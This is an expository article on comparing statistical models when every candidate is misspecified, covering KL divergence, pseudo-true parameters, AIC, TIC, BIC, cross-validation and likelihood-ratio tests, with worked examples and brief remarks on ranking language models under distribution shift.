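# Comparing models when all of them are wrong, and ranking AI systems on data missing from training

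## What model comparison means when every candidate is wrong

Model comparison is the branch of statistics that ranks rival models of the same data. A statistical model here is anything that assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Examples are a bell curve for people's heights, a regression that gives a range of likely prices for a house of a certain size, and a language model that gives a probability to each possible next word. Most models come in families. The bell curve, or normal distribution, is a family with two adjustable numbers, or *parameters* (its mean and its variance). Fitting a family means using data to pick one member of it.

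Textbooks usually present model comparison as a search for the candidate that produced the data. White (1982) pointed out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that the classical theory of fitting relies on a similar assumption, that the distribution that generated the data belongs to the family the statistician chose. In many circumstances, perhaps most, nobody can be confident that it does. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph on the subject, allowed that a completely correct model may have existed at some point in the history of statistics, but wrote that it would be "stupid" to "assume that it is at all common".

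When every candidate model is wrong, a ranking is usually understood to order them by how much probability they assign to what actually happens, since none of them is true.

### Scoring models without knowing the truth

The *data-generating process* is whatever actually produces the observations, and $g$ is its distribution. A candidate model $p$ gives each outcome $y$ a probability $p(y)$, or a probability density if $y$ is continuous. The *likelihood* of the model is the probability it gives to the observed data as a whole. For independent observations that is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and each term $\log p(y)$ is the *log score* for one observation. Higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 80% scores −0.22 when it rains, one who gave it 50% scores −0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.6, so a confident mistake lowers the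 score much more than an uncertain forecast does.

The log score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection*, give the standard case for it. It is *proper*, which means that forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is also *local*, which means that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Up to a change of scale, no other score has both properties.

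The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average log score that a model loses against the data-generating process itself:

$$KL(g,p) = E_g[\log g(y)] - E_g[\log p(y)],$$

where $E_g$ is an average over outcomes drawn from $g$. It is zero if $p$ equals $g$ and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it without knowing $g$, which looks fatal. But subtract the divergences of two candidates:

$$KL(g,p_1) - KL(g,p_2) = \{E_g[\log g(y)] - E_g[\log p_1(y)]\} - \{E_g[\log g(y)] - E_g[\log p_2(y)]\}$$
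$$= E_g[\log p_2(y)] - E_g[\log p_1(y)].$$

The term $E_g[\log g(y)]$ is the negative of the *entropy* of the process, which measures how unpredictable the process itself is. This term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them. That leaves the difference between their average log scores, which we can estimate by scoring both models on fresh observations from $g$.

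The same cancellation happens with any proper score. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) defines a divergence as the score the truth would get minus the score the model gets, and the unknown part cancels when two models are compared. The choice of score matters more when every candidate is wrong. Every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first if it is on the list, but two such scores can rank wrong models differently, so choosing the log score means choosing which errors to care about.

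The algebra also discards the absolute scale, so the comparison can't show whether the better model fits well. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) estimates each candidate's divergence using a flexible reference model. In one of its simulations, the reference model missed a subtle cyclical pattern in the data. The estimates of the candidates' own divergences were off, but the estimated difference between them was accurate. In another simulation, the comparison gave one candidate a probability of 1 against its rival, even though both fit the data poorly, with measures of absolute fit close to zero.

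### The closest member of a wrong family

A family is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters reproduces the data-generating process. Maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable, returns an answer for such a family all the same. White asked what that answer is an estimate of. As data accumulate, the average log score in the sample approaches the average under $g$, and so (under regularity conditions) the parameters that maximise the one approach the parameters that maximise the other:

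$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta E_g[\log p(y|\theta)] = \arg\min_\theta KL(g, p_\theta).$$

This $\theta^*$ is the *pseudo-true parameter*, the setting that brings a wrong family as close to the process as it can get. White credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber (1967) with addressing the convergence question earlier and independently, Berk from the Bayesian side and Huber from the classical one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the posterior distribution, which is the spread of probability over parameter values given the data. He showed that it ends up confined to a set that may hold more than one point, and gave an example in which it never settles down within that set. The pseudo-true parameter is therefore not always unique, because two members of a wrong family can be equally close to the process. Kleijn and van der Vaart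 (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, later proved that the posterior also gathers near the KL-minimising points in models with infinitely many parameters.

An example with skewed data makes this concrete. Let waiting times at a counter follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute: short waits are common, long waits are rare, and no wait is negative. Now fit a normal distribution to them. The expected log score of a normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is

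$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{Var(y) + (E[y]-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which peaks at $\mu = E[y]$ and $\sigma^2 = Var(y)$. Skewness does not enter at all. Both values equal 1 here, so with enough data the fit converges on a bell curve centred at one minute with a standard deviation of one minute. Its mean and variance are exactly right. It also puts 16% of its probability on negative waits, it has its median at 1 minute where the process has 0.69, and it gives waits of more than four minutes a probability of 0.13% where the process gives 1.8%. White's abstract warns that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest", and the waiting times show both halves of that: fine for the mean, wrong for the median, however much data comes in.

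A second candidate, the log-normal distribution, treats the logarithm of the wait as normal. It is also wrong. At its pseudo-true parameters, its average log score is −1.09, compared with −1.42 for the normal. The true exponential distribution would score −1, so the divergences are 0.09 for the log-normal and 0.42 for the normal. The gap between the two models is 0.33 per observation whether one subtracts the scores or the divergences, so a statistician could estimate it from the scores alone, without knowing the true distribution.

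Misspecification also makes a fitted model's reported standard errors unreliable. In the usual theory, the sampling variance of the estimates is $I^{-1}/n$, where $I$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood and $n$ is the number of observations. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes White's replacement, the "sandwich" $I^{-1}JI^{-1}/n$, where $J$ measures how much the slope of the log score varies between observations. The two formulas agree if the model is right. For the normal fitted to waiting times, the estimate of the variance has a sampling variance of $8/n$, but the model implies $2/n$, so the real standard error is twice the reported one. Bayesian posteriors have the same problem because, as Li and colleagues note, their large-sample width depends on $I^{-1}$ whether or not the model is right.

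### Closest family, best predictor, true model

People who ask which model is best may want to know which family contains the member closest to the process that generated the data, which *fitted* model will predict new cases best, or which model is true. These questions can have different answers. In a small example, measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 1. Family A fixes the mean at 0, Family B estimates it from the data, and both take the variance as known.

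Family B contains the truth, so its best member has a divergence of zero, while A is stuck at $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$. On closeness and on truth B wins. But nobody gets to use B's best member. They use the member that the data pick out, and with $n$ observations its expected divergence is $1/(2n)$. At fifty observations that comes to 0.01, twice as bad as A. The false model predicts better than the true one until the sample reaches a hundred, and only after that does B pull ahead. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) makes the general point that predictors from a simplified model can beat predictors from the true but complex one, at least before the sample grows very large. (Information criteria charge each family a penalty for fitting on account of this kind of error.)

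The same distinction applies to machine learning. A released language model is a fitted model, one set of numbers produced by one training run. Comparing two such models can show which predicts a certain body of text better, but not which architecture would do better if trained on ten times the data.

Li and colleagues describe two strands of work on model comparison. In one, statisticians look for the "true" model by asking which candidate best explains the observed data, and in the other, they ask which candidate best predicts future observations from the same source. Yao expresses the difference in terms of utility. If a statistician receives a utility of 1 for naming the model that generated the data and 0 for naming any other, the expected utility of choosing a model is its posterior probability. If the utility is instead the log score on the next observation, the best choice is the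 model with the highest expected log score. When none of the candidates generated the data, every choice has a utility of 0 under the first scheme, so the search for the true model has no correct answer, but the log score can still rank the candidates.

### What anyone can say about the process

An expected log score is an average under $g$, so how to estimate it depends on what the statistician can say about $g$. In 1994, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted the possibilities into three settings, whose names are still used.

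- *M-closed*: the data-generating process is one of the models in the list, though nobody knows which. Computer simulations can satisfy this, because their authors wrote the process. Yao regards them as rare exceptions.
- *M-complete*: the process is outside the list, but the statistician can write down a model that they believe describes it. They still want one from the list, say because the full description is too slow to compute or too hard to explain to anyone. They can then score each candidate by averaging over outcomes that the believed model predicts.
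- *M-open*: the process is outside the list and nobody can write it down. It may be too hard conceptually or computationally, or the time or the expertise may be lacking.

The distinction between M-complete and M-open depends on what the statistician knows as much as on the world. According to *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, the main difference is whether anyone has formulated an acceptable belief model. Statisticians also disagree somewhat about what M-open implies. The *Cheat Sheet* takes it to mean that no true model exists, whereas Yao's definition allows for one that nobody can specify. Vehtari and Ojanen object to postulating a true model merely to build practical methods. In a compromise that *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls the *M-completed* view, statisticians give up on a true model but still construct a rich reference model and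 judge the candidates by it.

AI systems belong in the M-open setting. The process that produced a language model's training text includes everyone who wrote it, their reasons for writing, their readers and the software that collected the pages. Nobody can write down the probability that this process continues a given sentence with a given word. We only have samples from it. Much of ordinary statistics is in the same position. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls M-open the more realistic framework for economic modelling, and *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) says that in real life "we are just about always in the M-open scenario".

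The *Cheat Sheet* mentions a debate over whether the automated collection of massive data makes problems M-complete or M-open. One could treat a problem as M-complete by training an enormous model, declaring it the believed description of the process, and grading smaller models against it. The grades would then measure resemblance to the big model. Yao's objection to belief models in general seems to me to apply here. However flexible such a model is, there is little reason to think that it reflects the truth, and nobody can verify or remove the bias it brings into the grading. A system trained on the output of a known program, such as a game simulator, is an exception to this objection.

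In the M-open setting, the observed data have to be used in place of the process. The standard method is *cross-validation*, which sets one observation aside, fits the model to the others, records its log score on the one set aside, and repeats this for every observation. The average of these scores estimates the expected log score on new data without any description of $g$. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* explains that the method re-uses the observed data as if they were draws from the distribution of future data.

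### Every divergence is an average over some distribution

That re-use is safe only if future data resemble past data. In the waiting-time example, the log-normal beat the normal by an average of 0.33 per observation over all waits. Yet the normal gives the higher density to every wait between about 0.8 and 3.1 minutes, and the log-normal's lead comes from very short waits and long ones. If the same two fitted models were applied to another counter, where every wait lasts between one and three minutes, the normal would win on every customer. The ranking reverses, though neither model has changed, because the average is taken over different waits.

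An expected log score is always an average over some distribution, even when the notation omits it. Scores on held-out data are usually for the *training distribution*, the one that produced the data used for fitting. The cases a model meets in use come from the *deployment distribution*, which may be different. A true model gives the right probabilities for every input, so it has zero divergence under any mix of inputs. Wrong models err on different inputs, so their ranking depends on how often those inputs occur. Whether a ranking under one distribution holds under another is therefore a separate question from whether the ranking was right to begin with. That question is hard to answer when the two distributions contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, and harder when deployment brings cases that the training distribution could never have produced.

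## Information criteria under misspecification

An expected log score is an average over fresh observations, but a statistician usually has only one sample and has already used it to fit the candidate models. An information criterion starts from the log score on that same sample and subtracts a correction for using it twice. The best known is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Its correction is the number of fitted parameters, which is the right amount if the model is correct or nearly so. For a misspecified model, the right amount can be smaller or several times larger.

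### Why a fitted model scores too well on its own data

Write $\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \log p(y_i|\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of $n$ observations and $L(\theta) = E_g[\log p(y|\theta)]$ for the expected log score on one fresh observation. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the peak of $\ell$, and the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$ is the peak of $L$. We want to know $nL(\hat\theta)$, the expected score of the fitted model on a fresh sample of the same size. What we have is $\ell(\hat\theta)$. The average gap between them splits into two parts:

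$$E[\ell(\hat\theta) - nL(\hat\theta)] = E[\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta^*)] + E[nL(\theta^*) - nL(\hat\theta)].$$

The split works because $\theta^*$ does not depend on the sample, so $\ell(\theta^*)$ averages to $nL(\theta^*)$. Neither part can be negative. The estimate $\hat\theta$ fits the old data better than $\theta^*$ does because it also fits chance features of that sample, and it fits new data worse because those features don't recur.

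Both parts measure a drop from a peak, and near its peak a smooth function looks like a parabola. Let $J$ be the curvature of $L$ at $\theta^*$, with its sign changed to make it positive. With one parameter, each part is then about $\tfrac{n}{2}J(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$, so together they come to $nJ(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$. To average this we need the variance of $\hat\theta$, which White's sandwich formula gives as $J^{-1}KJ^{-1}/n$. Here $K$ is the variance, from one observation to the next, of the slope of the log score at $\theta^*$. (The sandwich formula earlier used $I$ for this curvature and $J$ for this variance. Writers on information criteria commonly use $J$ and $K$.) The sample size cancels, which leaves $K/J$. With several parameters, $J$ and $K$ are matrices and the same steps give

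$$E[\ell(\hat\theta) - nL(\hat\theta)] \approx \mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If the model is correct, $J$ and $K$ are equal. Then $J^{-1}K$ is the identity matrix, and its trace is the number of parameters, $P$. Subtracting $P$ from the log-likelihood and multiplying by −2, which is only a convention, gives

$$AIC = -2\ell(\hat\theta) + 2P,$$

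and lower values are better.

We can check this with the earlier example, where the true mean is 0.1. Family B estimates the mean with a known variance of 1, so $J = K = 1$ and the gap is one unit. Half of the gap is the loss on new data ($1/(2n)$ per observation, as before), and the other half is the excess fit to old data. Family A fixes the mean at 0, so it estimates nothing and has no gap. The average AICs of the two families are equal at $n = 100$, the sample size at which they predict equally well.

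### Two normal models for which counting parameters fails

Suppose the data have variance 4, and a statistician fits a normal model with a free mean $\mu$ and a variance fixed at 1. The log score of an observation is $-(y-\mu)^2/2$ plus a constant. Its slope in $\mu$ is $y-\mu$, which has variance $K = 4$, and its curvature is $J = 1$. The penalty should therefore be $K/J = 4$, although the model has one parameter.

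We can check this case exactly. The fitted mean is the sample average. The squared deviations from it sum, on average, to $4(n-1)$ for the old data and $4n+4$ for $n$ fresh observations. Half the difference is 4 at every sample size.

An error of this size can change which model AIC selects. Suppose the true mean is 0 and a rival model fixes the mean at 0. Estimating the mean then brings no real improvement, but it always raises the log-likelihood a little. Twice the gain is 4 times the square of a standard normal variable, and AIC favours the larger model whenever that exceeds 2, which happens 48% of the time. If the model's variance were right, it would happen 16% of the time, and using the correct penalty of 4 also gives 16%. For data with variance 1/4, the correct penalty is 0.25, so AIC penalises the extra parameter too heavily.

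Physicists use this model whenever their measurements come with error bars. *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models* (Maier, 2013) shows that AIC remains valid for regressions with a known error variance even if the regression curve is wrong. This is because $K$ depends on how much the data scatter, which a wrong curve doesn't change. But the assumed variance has to be correct. If the error bars are half as long as they should be, the correct penalty is 4 per parameter, as it was for the statistician above.

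Now let the variance be free as well, so that the model has two parameters. At the pseudo-true values the matrix $J$ is diagonal, with entries $1/\sigma^2$ for the mean and $1/(2\sigma^4)$ for the variance. The corresponding entries of $K$ are $1/\sigma^2$ and $(\kappa-1)/(4\sigma^4)$, where $\kappa$ is the *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by $\sigma^4$. Dividing entry by entry and adding gives

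$$\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K) = 1 + \frac{\kappa-1}{2}.$$

Normal data have a kurtosis of 3, so the correct penalty is 2, the same as AIC's. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, with a kurtosis of 6, so the penalty should be 3.5. The exponential waiting times in the previous section have a kurtosis of 9, which gives a penalty of 5. This agrees with the sandwich formula, which showed that the sampling variance of the estimated variance was four times what the model implied. That ratio contributes 4 to the penalty, and the mean contributes 1.

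### Estimating the trace

In 1976, Kei Takeuchi proposed using the trace itself as the penalty. His criterion is

$$TIC = -2\ell(\hat\theta) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K).$$

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection*, examined when these derivations hold exactly. The standard argument shows that the terms left out of the parabola shrink towards zero in probability as the sample grows. That doesn't make their *average* shrink, because a rare but enormous error can keep an average large, and the textbooks that the note lists simply assume the problem away. The note replaces that assumption with explicit conditions:

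- The log-likelihood has second derivatives, and these change smoothly with the parameters.
- The sampling errors in the average slope and the average curvature at $\theta^*$, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, have bounded variance.
- The estimation error $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ has a bounded fourth moment and is close to a linear function of the average slope.

Under these conditions, the average of TIC converges to −2 times the expected log score on a fresh sample. For AIC the note needs one more condition, that $J$ and $K$ become equal as the sample grows, and this is what "a good approximation" to the process means in the theory. The observations don't have to be independent, since the conditions also cover time series whose dependence fades quickly enough. (They do need an invertible curvature matrix, which neural networks usually lack.)

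The TIC in this theorem contains the true $J$ and $K$, which are unknown. In practice, they have to be estimated from the data, and the estimates are poor in small samples. In the normal model, for example, the penalty depends on fourth powers of the deviations. When the distribution is heavy-tailed, rare extreme values account for much of the average fourth power. A small sample often contains none of them, so the estimated kurtosis is usually too low.

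In *A Study on the Bias-Correction Effect of the AIC for Selecting Variables*, Yanagihara, Kamo and colleagues (2017) simulated four related outcomes that depend on a polynomial in one variable. They fitted normal regressions of increasing degree and recorded how often each criterion found the degree that predicts best. With 30 observations, Laplace-type errors and 15 candidate degrees, AIC found it 49% of the time in one setting, while TIC, which is meant to correct AIC for this kind of misspecification, found it 12% of the time. With 100 observations the figures were 84% and 77%. The estimated kurtosis term was close to zero in the small samples, so TIC had almost as much bias as AIC and more noise. They also point out that TIC keeps a constant bias in regression if the curve is wrong, and that a less biased criterion is not guaranteed to select better, because removing bias usually adds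 variance.

Another correction, AICc, adjusts for small samples, but its derivation assumes a correct model. For a normal regression with $k$ coefficients and an unknown error variance, it replaces the penalty $2(k+1)$ with $2(k+1)n/(n-k-2)$. Maier lists astrophysics papers that applied AICc to data with known error bars, where plain AIC is the right choice. Maier also shows that when the error variance has to be estimated, misspecification can shift AICc by an unknown amount.

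### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Cross-validation, as the previous section described it, leaves out one observation at a time and needs no formula for the penalty. Its total score is

$$CV = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i|\hat\theta_{-i}),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the estimate from all the data except $y_i$. Other versions leave out a larger block each time, which needs fewer fits.

In 1977, Mervyn Stone showed that leave-one-out cross-validation and the trace penalty agree in large samples. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the log score of observation $i$ at $\hat\theta$. Because $\hat\theta$ maximizes the total log score, the slopes sum to zero, so those of the other $n-1$ observations sum to $-s_i$. Refitting without observation $i$ therefore moves the estimate by about $-J^{-1}s_i/n$, which lowers the log score of observation $i$ by about $s_i^T J^{-1}s_i/n$. These falls sum to about $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}\hat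 K)$, where $\hat K$ is the average of $s_i s_i^T$, which estimates $K$. Thus −2 times the cross-validated score is approximately TIC, and approximately AIC if the model is correct. Yanagihara and colleagues give the remaining difference between cross-validation and TIC as a term of order $1/n$.

So cross-validation applies the penalty for misspecification automatically, without anyone having to compute a matrix. It agrees with TIC only in large samples, though, and in small samples it can do much better. In the simulation where AIC found the best degree 49% of the time and TIC 12%, cross-validation found it 95% of the time. In a setting with two weak extra terms and 100 observations, cross-validation picked the best degree less often than AIC (41% of the time against 58%), but the average prediction errors were practically identical (8.870 and 8.871).

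Of the nine criteria in the study, cross-validation gave the noisiest estimate of the score itself. It still has a good record in selecting models, probably because its errors are common to all the candidates and cancel when the candidates are compared.

### BIC and the meaning of "consistent"

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, comes from a different calculation. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution $\pi(\theta)$ over parameter values chosen before seeing the data, and averages the likelihood over it:

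$$p(\mathbf y) = \int e^{\ell(\theta)}\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This average is the *marginal likelihood* of the family. As $n$ grows, the likelihood forms an ever narrower peak around $\hat\theta$. Replacing $\ell$ by a parabola there turns the integral into a normal one, which has a known value:

$$\log p(\mathbf y) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) - \frac{P}{2}\log n + \log\pi(\hat\theta) + \frac{P}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12\log|J|.$$

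The peak is about $1/\sqrt n$ wide in each direction, while the prior keeps its width, so each parameter multiplies the marginal likelihood by a factor of order $1/\sqrt n$. Dropping the terms that don't grow with $n$ and multiplying by −2 leaves

$$BIC = -2\ell(\hat\theta) + P\log n.$$

This calculation does not require the model to be true, and $K$ does not appear in it. Basu, Feng and Lv (2014), in *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models*, obtain an extra term, $-\log|J^{-1}K|$ on the scale of BIC, and call the result generalised BIC (GBIC). The extra term appears because they assume a prior that is well behaved after the parameters are rescaled by $K$. Like the other dropped terms, it stays bounded as $n$ grows if the number of parameters is fixed.

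Textbooks usually recommend BIC because it is *consistent*, meaning that if the true model is on the list, the probability of selecting it goes to 1 as data accumulate. When no model is true, the natural replacement for consistency is to select, with probability going to 1, the smallest of the families that come closest to the data-generating process in KL divergence. If one family's best member is strictly closer than every other family's, its lead in log-likelihood grows in proportion to $n$. That lead outgrows both AIC's penalty of $2P$ and BIC's penalty of $P\log n$, so both criteria end up selecting that family.

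AIC and BIC behave differently when two nested families are equally close to the truth, as when a useless variable is added to a regression. The variable raises the log-likelihood by an amount that neither disappears nor grows as the sample gets larger. AIC's fixed penalty therefore admits the variable at the same rate at every large sample size (16% for one parameter in a correct model), while BIC's penalty of $\log n$ eventually excludes it. If the model is misspecified, this can require a very large sample. For the normal model with its variance wrongly fixed at 1, BIC admits the useless mean in 28% of samples of 100 and 13% of samples of 10,000, compared with 3% and 0.2% when the variance is right.

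Consistency in this sense also fails for some pairs of families. If two families are not nested and their best members are different but equally close to the true distribution, the difference in log-likelihood fluctuates on the scale of $\sqrt n$, which is larger than the $\log n$ scale of BIC's penalty. BIC may then select the bigger family in large samples about as often as the smaller one.

AIC estimates how well the *fitted* model will predict at the present sample size, whereas BIC approximates the support that the data give to the model *family*. In the example with a true mean of 0.1, Family B predicts better above 100 observations, but on average BIC favours the false Family A until about 530. Between those sample sizes, BIC tends to select a model that is both false and the worse predictor, despite its reputation for finding the true model. AIC is therefore the better choice here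 for forecasting from 300 observations, while BIC is better for keeping useless parameters out as data accumulate.

### When a wrong narrow model beats a wide one

Family A's success in small samples is an instance of a general result. Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, considers a narrow model that fixes one parameter $\gamma$ at a value $\gamma_0$ and a wide model that estimates it. The wide model is correct. The true $\gamma$ lies at a distance $\delta/\sqrt n$ from $\gamma_0$, close enough that bias and sampling noise are of similar size. For any quantity that one might want to estimate, $n$ times the mean squared error is approximately

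$$\tau_0^2 + b^2\delta^2 \ \text{(narrow model)}, \qquad \tau_0^2 + b^2\kappa_\gamma^2 \ \text{(wide model)}.$$

Here $\tau_0^2$ is the noise that both models share, $b$ measures how strongly an error in $\gamma$ affects the quantity, and $\kappa_\gamma^2/n$ is the sampling variance of the estimate of $\gamma$. The narrow model therefore does better whenever

$$|\gamma-\gamma_0| \le \frac{\kappa_\gamma}{\sqrt n}.$$

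Because $b$ cancels, the limit is the same whether one estimates the mean, the median or a tail probability. For Family A, $\kappa_\gamma = 1$, and a true mean of 0.1 is within the limit up to $n = 100$.

Hjort works out several such limits. The Weibull family extends the exponential distribution with a shape parameter, which is 1 in the exponential case. The exponential model gives better estimates than the Weibull model as long as the true shape is within $0.779/\sqrt n$ of 1, or between 0.92 and 1.08 with 100 observations. A normal model gives better estimates than a *t* model (a bell curve with heavier tails) if the data come from a *t* distribution with at least $1.458\sqrt n$ degrees of freedom, or about 15 at that sample size.

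These margins are narrow, and a statistician can seldom tell whether the truth lies within them. At the limit, the usual 5% test detects the misspecification only 17% of the time. AIC selects the narrow model there with a probability of 65%, compared with 84% if the narrow model is exactly right. AIC moves to the wide model when the squared test statistic for $\gamma$ exceeds 2, which is somewhat stricter than the threshold of 1 suggested by the limit above.

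Even when the narrow model gives the better estimate, its nominal 90% confidence interval covers the truth less than 90% of the time under any departure that affects the quantity of interest. Hjort proposes keeping the narrow estimate but taking the interval from the wide model or from resampling. The result also depends on the wide model being right. With several possible departures at once, the limit depends on what one wants to estimate, and Hjort criticises AIC and BIC for not accounting for this.

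Yanagihara and colleagues found the same pattern in regression simulations. With 30 observations, the polynomial that predicted best had a lower degree than the true one in four of their six settings, but with 100 observations this happened in one.

### Searching among thousands of variables

The theory so far assumes a small number of candidates and a growing sample, but in genetics or finance there may be thousands of possible explanatory variables and a few hundred observations. In 2014, Jinchi Lv and Jun Liu derived versions of AIC and BIC for misspecified regressions, but only for a fixed number of variables. Their generalised AIC (GAIC) uses an estimate of $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K)$, as TIC does. Their GBIC$_p$ extends GBIC with a prior that gives less probability to models whose fitted parameters are expected to be further from the pseudo-true ones.

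*Large-Scale Model Selection with Misspecification* (Demirkaya, Feng and colleagues, 2018) tested these criteria on simulated data. The outcome depended on five variables through the curved function $x^3/(x^2+1)$, plus noise, but the fitted models were all linear regressions. Each data set had 200 observations and between 100 and 3,200 candidate variables. An automatic procedure, the lasso, produced models of different sizes, and each criterion picked one. The target was the linear model with exactly the five relevant variables. That model is still wrong because it is linear, but the variables it leaves out carry no information about the outcome.

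| Criterion | Picked exactly the five, 100 variables | Picked exactly the five, 3,200 variables | Irrelevant variables included, 100 | Irrelevant variables included, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1% | 0% | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| BIC | 71% | 5% | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| GAIC | 5% | 3% | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| GBIC$_p$ | 92% | 45% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| HGBIC$_p$ | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Every selected model contained the five relevant variables, so all the mistakes were models that were too large. They also predicted worse. With 3,200 variables, the mean squared prediction error was 1.17 for AIC, 0.93 for BIC and 0.80 for HGBIC$_p$, the criterion that the paper introduces. For a model with $d$ variables out of $p$, it is

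$$HGBIC_p = -2\ell(\hat\theta) + 2d\log(p\sqrt n) + \mathrm{tr}(\hat H) - \log|\hat H|,$$

where $\hat H$ estimates $J^{-1}K$.

Much of this failure seems to come from searching over many variables rather than from misspecification. With 3,200 variables and 200 observations, the logarithmic term in HGBIC$_p$ adds a penalty of 21.4 per variable, compared with 5.3 for BIC and 2 for AIC. The terms in $\hat H$ would add about 1 per variable in a correct model. The logarithmic penalty is so large because of the search. Even in a correct model, the best-fitting of 3,200 irrelevant variables would typically improve $-2\ell$ by roughly 13, which is far above the BIC threshold. GAIC, which corrects for misspecification but not for the search, picked the right five variables at most 5% of the time.

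Basu and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They simulated data sets of 100 observations in which the outcome depended on ten variables, five of them strongly, and on the product of two of the strong ones. They then ran the selection with and without the product as an available term. With 3,200 candidate variables, BIC picked exactly the five strong ones in 84% of data sets when the product was available and in none when it was missing. The rate for their own criterion, an earlier relative of HGBIC$_p$, fell from 95% to 64%.

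The drop is weaker evidence of misspecification than it looks, because part of it would occur even in a correct model with the same amount of unexplained variance. The product has a variance of 1 and the random error only 0.0625, so leaving out the product makes the unexplained variance 17 times as large.

Correcting for misspecification can make variable selection worse. In a logistic regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes) with 300 observations and 400 variables, Demirkaya and colleagues found that AIC selected 35 irrelevant variables on average and GAIC selected 130. This is probably because a model with so many variables fits its own data almost perfectly, so the prediction errors used to estimate $K$ are close to zero. The estimated penalty is then also close to zero, when it should be largest. The same estimate worked tolerably well in the linear example.

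### Fresh data from the same source

All of these criteria evaluate a model under the distribution that produced the sample. AIC and TIC estimate a score on future data, which Li and colleagues (2024) describe as "generated by the same mechanism that gives the observed data". Cross-validation takes its test cases from the sample. BIC involves no future data, but in large samples it selects the families closest to the process under that same distribution.

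The derivation of AIC shows what goes wrong without this assumption. Its first step relied on $\ell(\theta^*)$ averaging to $nL(\theta^*)$, where $L$ is the expected score on a fresh case. If the fresh cases come from a deployment distribution $h$ instead of $g$, there is an extra gap of

$$n\{E_g[\log p(y|\theta^*)] - E_h[\log p(y|\theta^*)]\}.$$

This gap differs between wrong models and grows with $n$, while the trace stays the same. In the waiting-time example, both candidates have two parameters. With 1,000 waits, the log-normal's AIC is on average about 660 lower than the normal's. Replacing the parameter counts with the correct traces, 3.2 for the log-normal and 5 for the normal, changes the difference by less than 4. The normal still predicts better at the counter where every wait lasts between one and three minutes, and collecting more waits at the first counter would widen the log-normal's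 lead in AIC.

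## Likelihood-ratio tests under misspecification

An information criterion ranks two models without indicating how easily chance could have reversed the ranking. A likelihood-ratio test provides that indication. The statistician starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the larger or rival model is no better, and calculates how large a lead in log-likelihood chance would produce if the null were true. If the observed lead is larger than 95% of the leads due to chance, the statistician *rejects* the null at the 5% level. The test is therefore only as good as the assumed distribution of chance leads, and the textbook distribution holds only for a correct model.

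### Wilks' theorem and the step that needs a correct model

The textbook distribution comes from Samuel Wilks, who published it in 1938. It applies to *nested* families, where fixing $d$ parameters of the larger family gives the smaller one. The test statistic is twice the lead of the larger family:

$$D = 2\{\ell(\hat\theta_{large}) - \ell(\hat\theta_{small})\}.$$

$D$ can't be negative, because the larger family includes every distribution in the smaller one. Wilks showed that if the smaller family contains the true distribution, then in large samples $D$ follows a *chi-square* distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. For $d = 1$, the 5% threshold is 3.84, the square of 1.96.

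With one parameter the derivation is short. The smaller family fixes $\theta$ at $\theta_0$, and the larger one estimates it. Near its peak the log-likelihood is a parabola with curvature $nJ$, so

$$D \approx nJ(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^2.$$

Suppose the pseudo-true value is $\theta_0$, so that the larger family gets no closer to the data-generating process than the smaller one. The sandwich formula then gives $\hat\theta$ a variance of $K/(nJ^2)$ around $\theta_0$. Substituting this gives $D \approx (K/J)Z^2$, where $Z$ is standard normal. Under misspecification, $D$ therefore follows $K/J$ times a chi-square, which reduces to Wilks' chi-square when the model is correct and $J = K$. The same ratio replaced the parameter count in Takeuchi's criterion.

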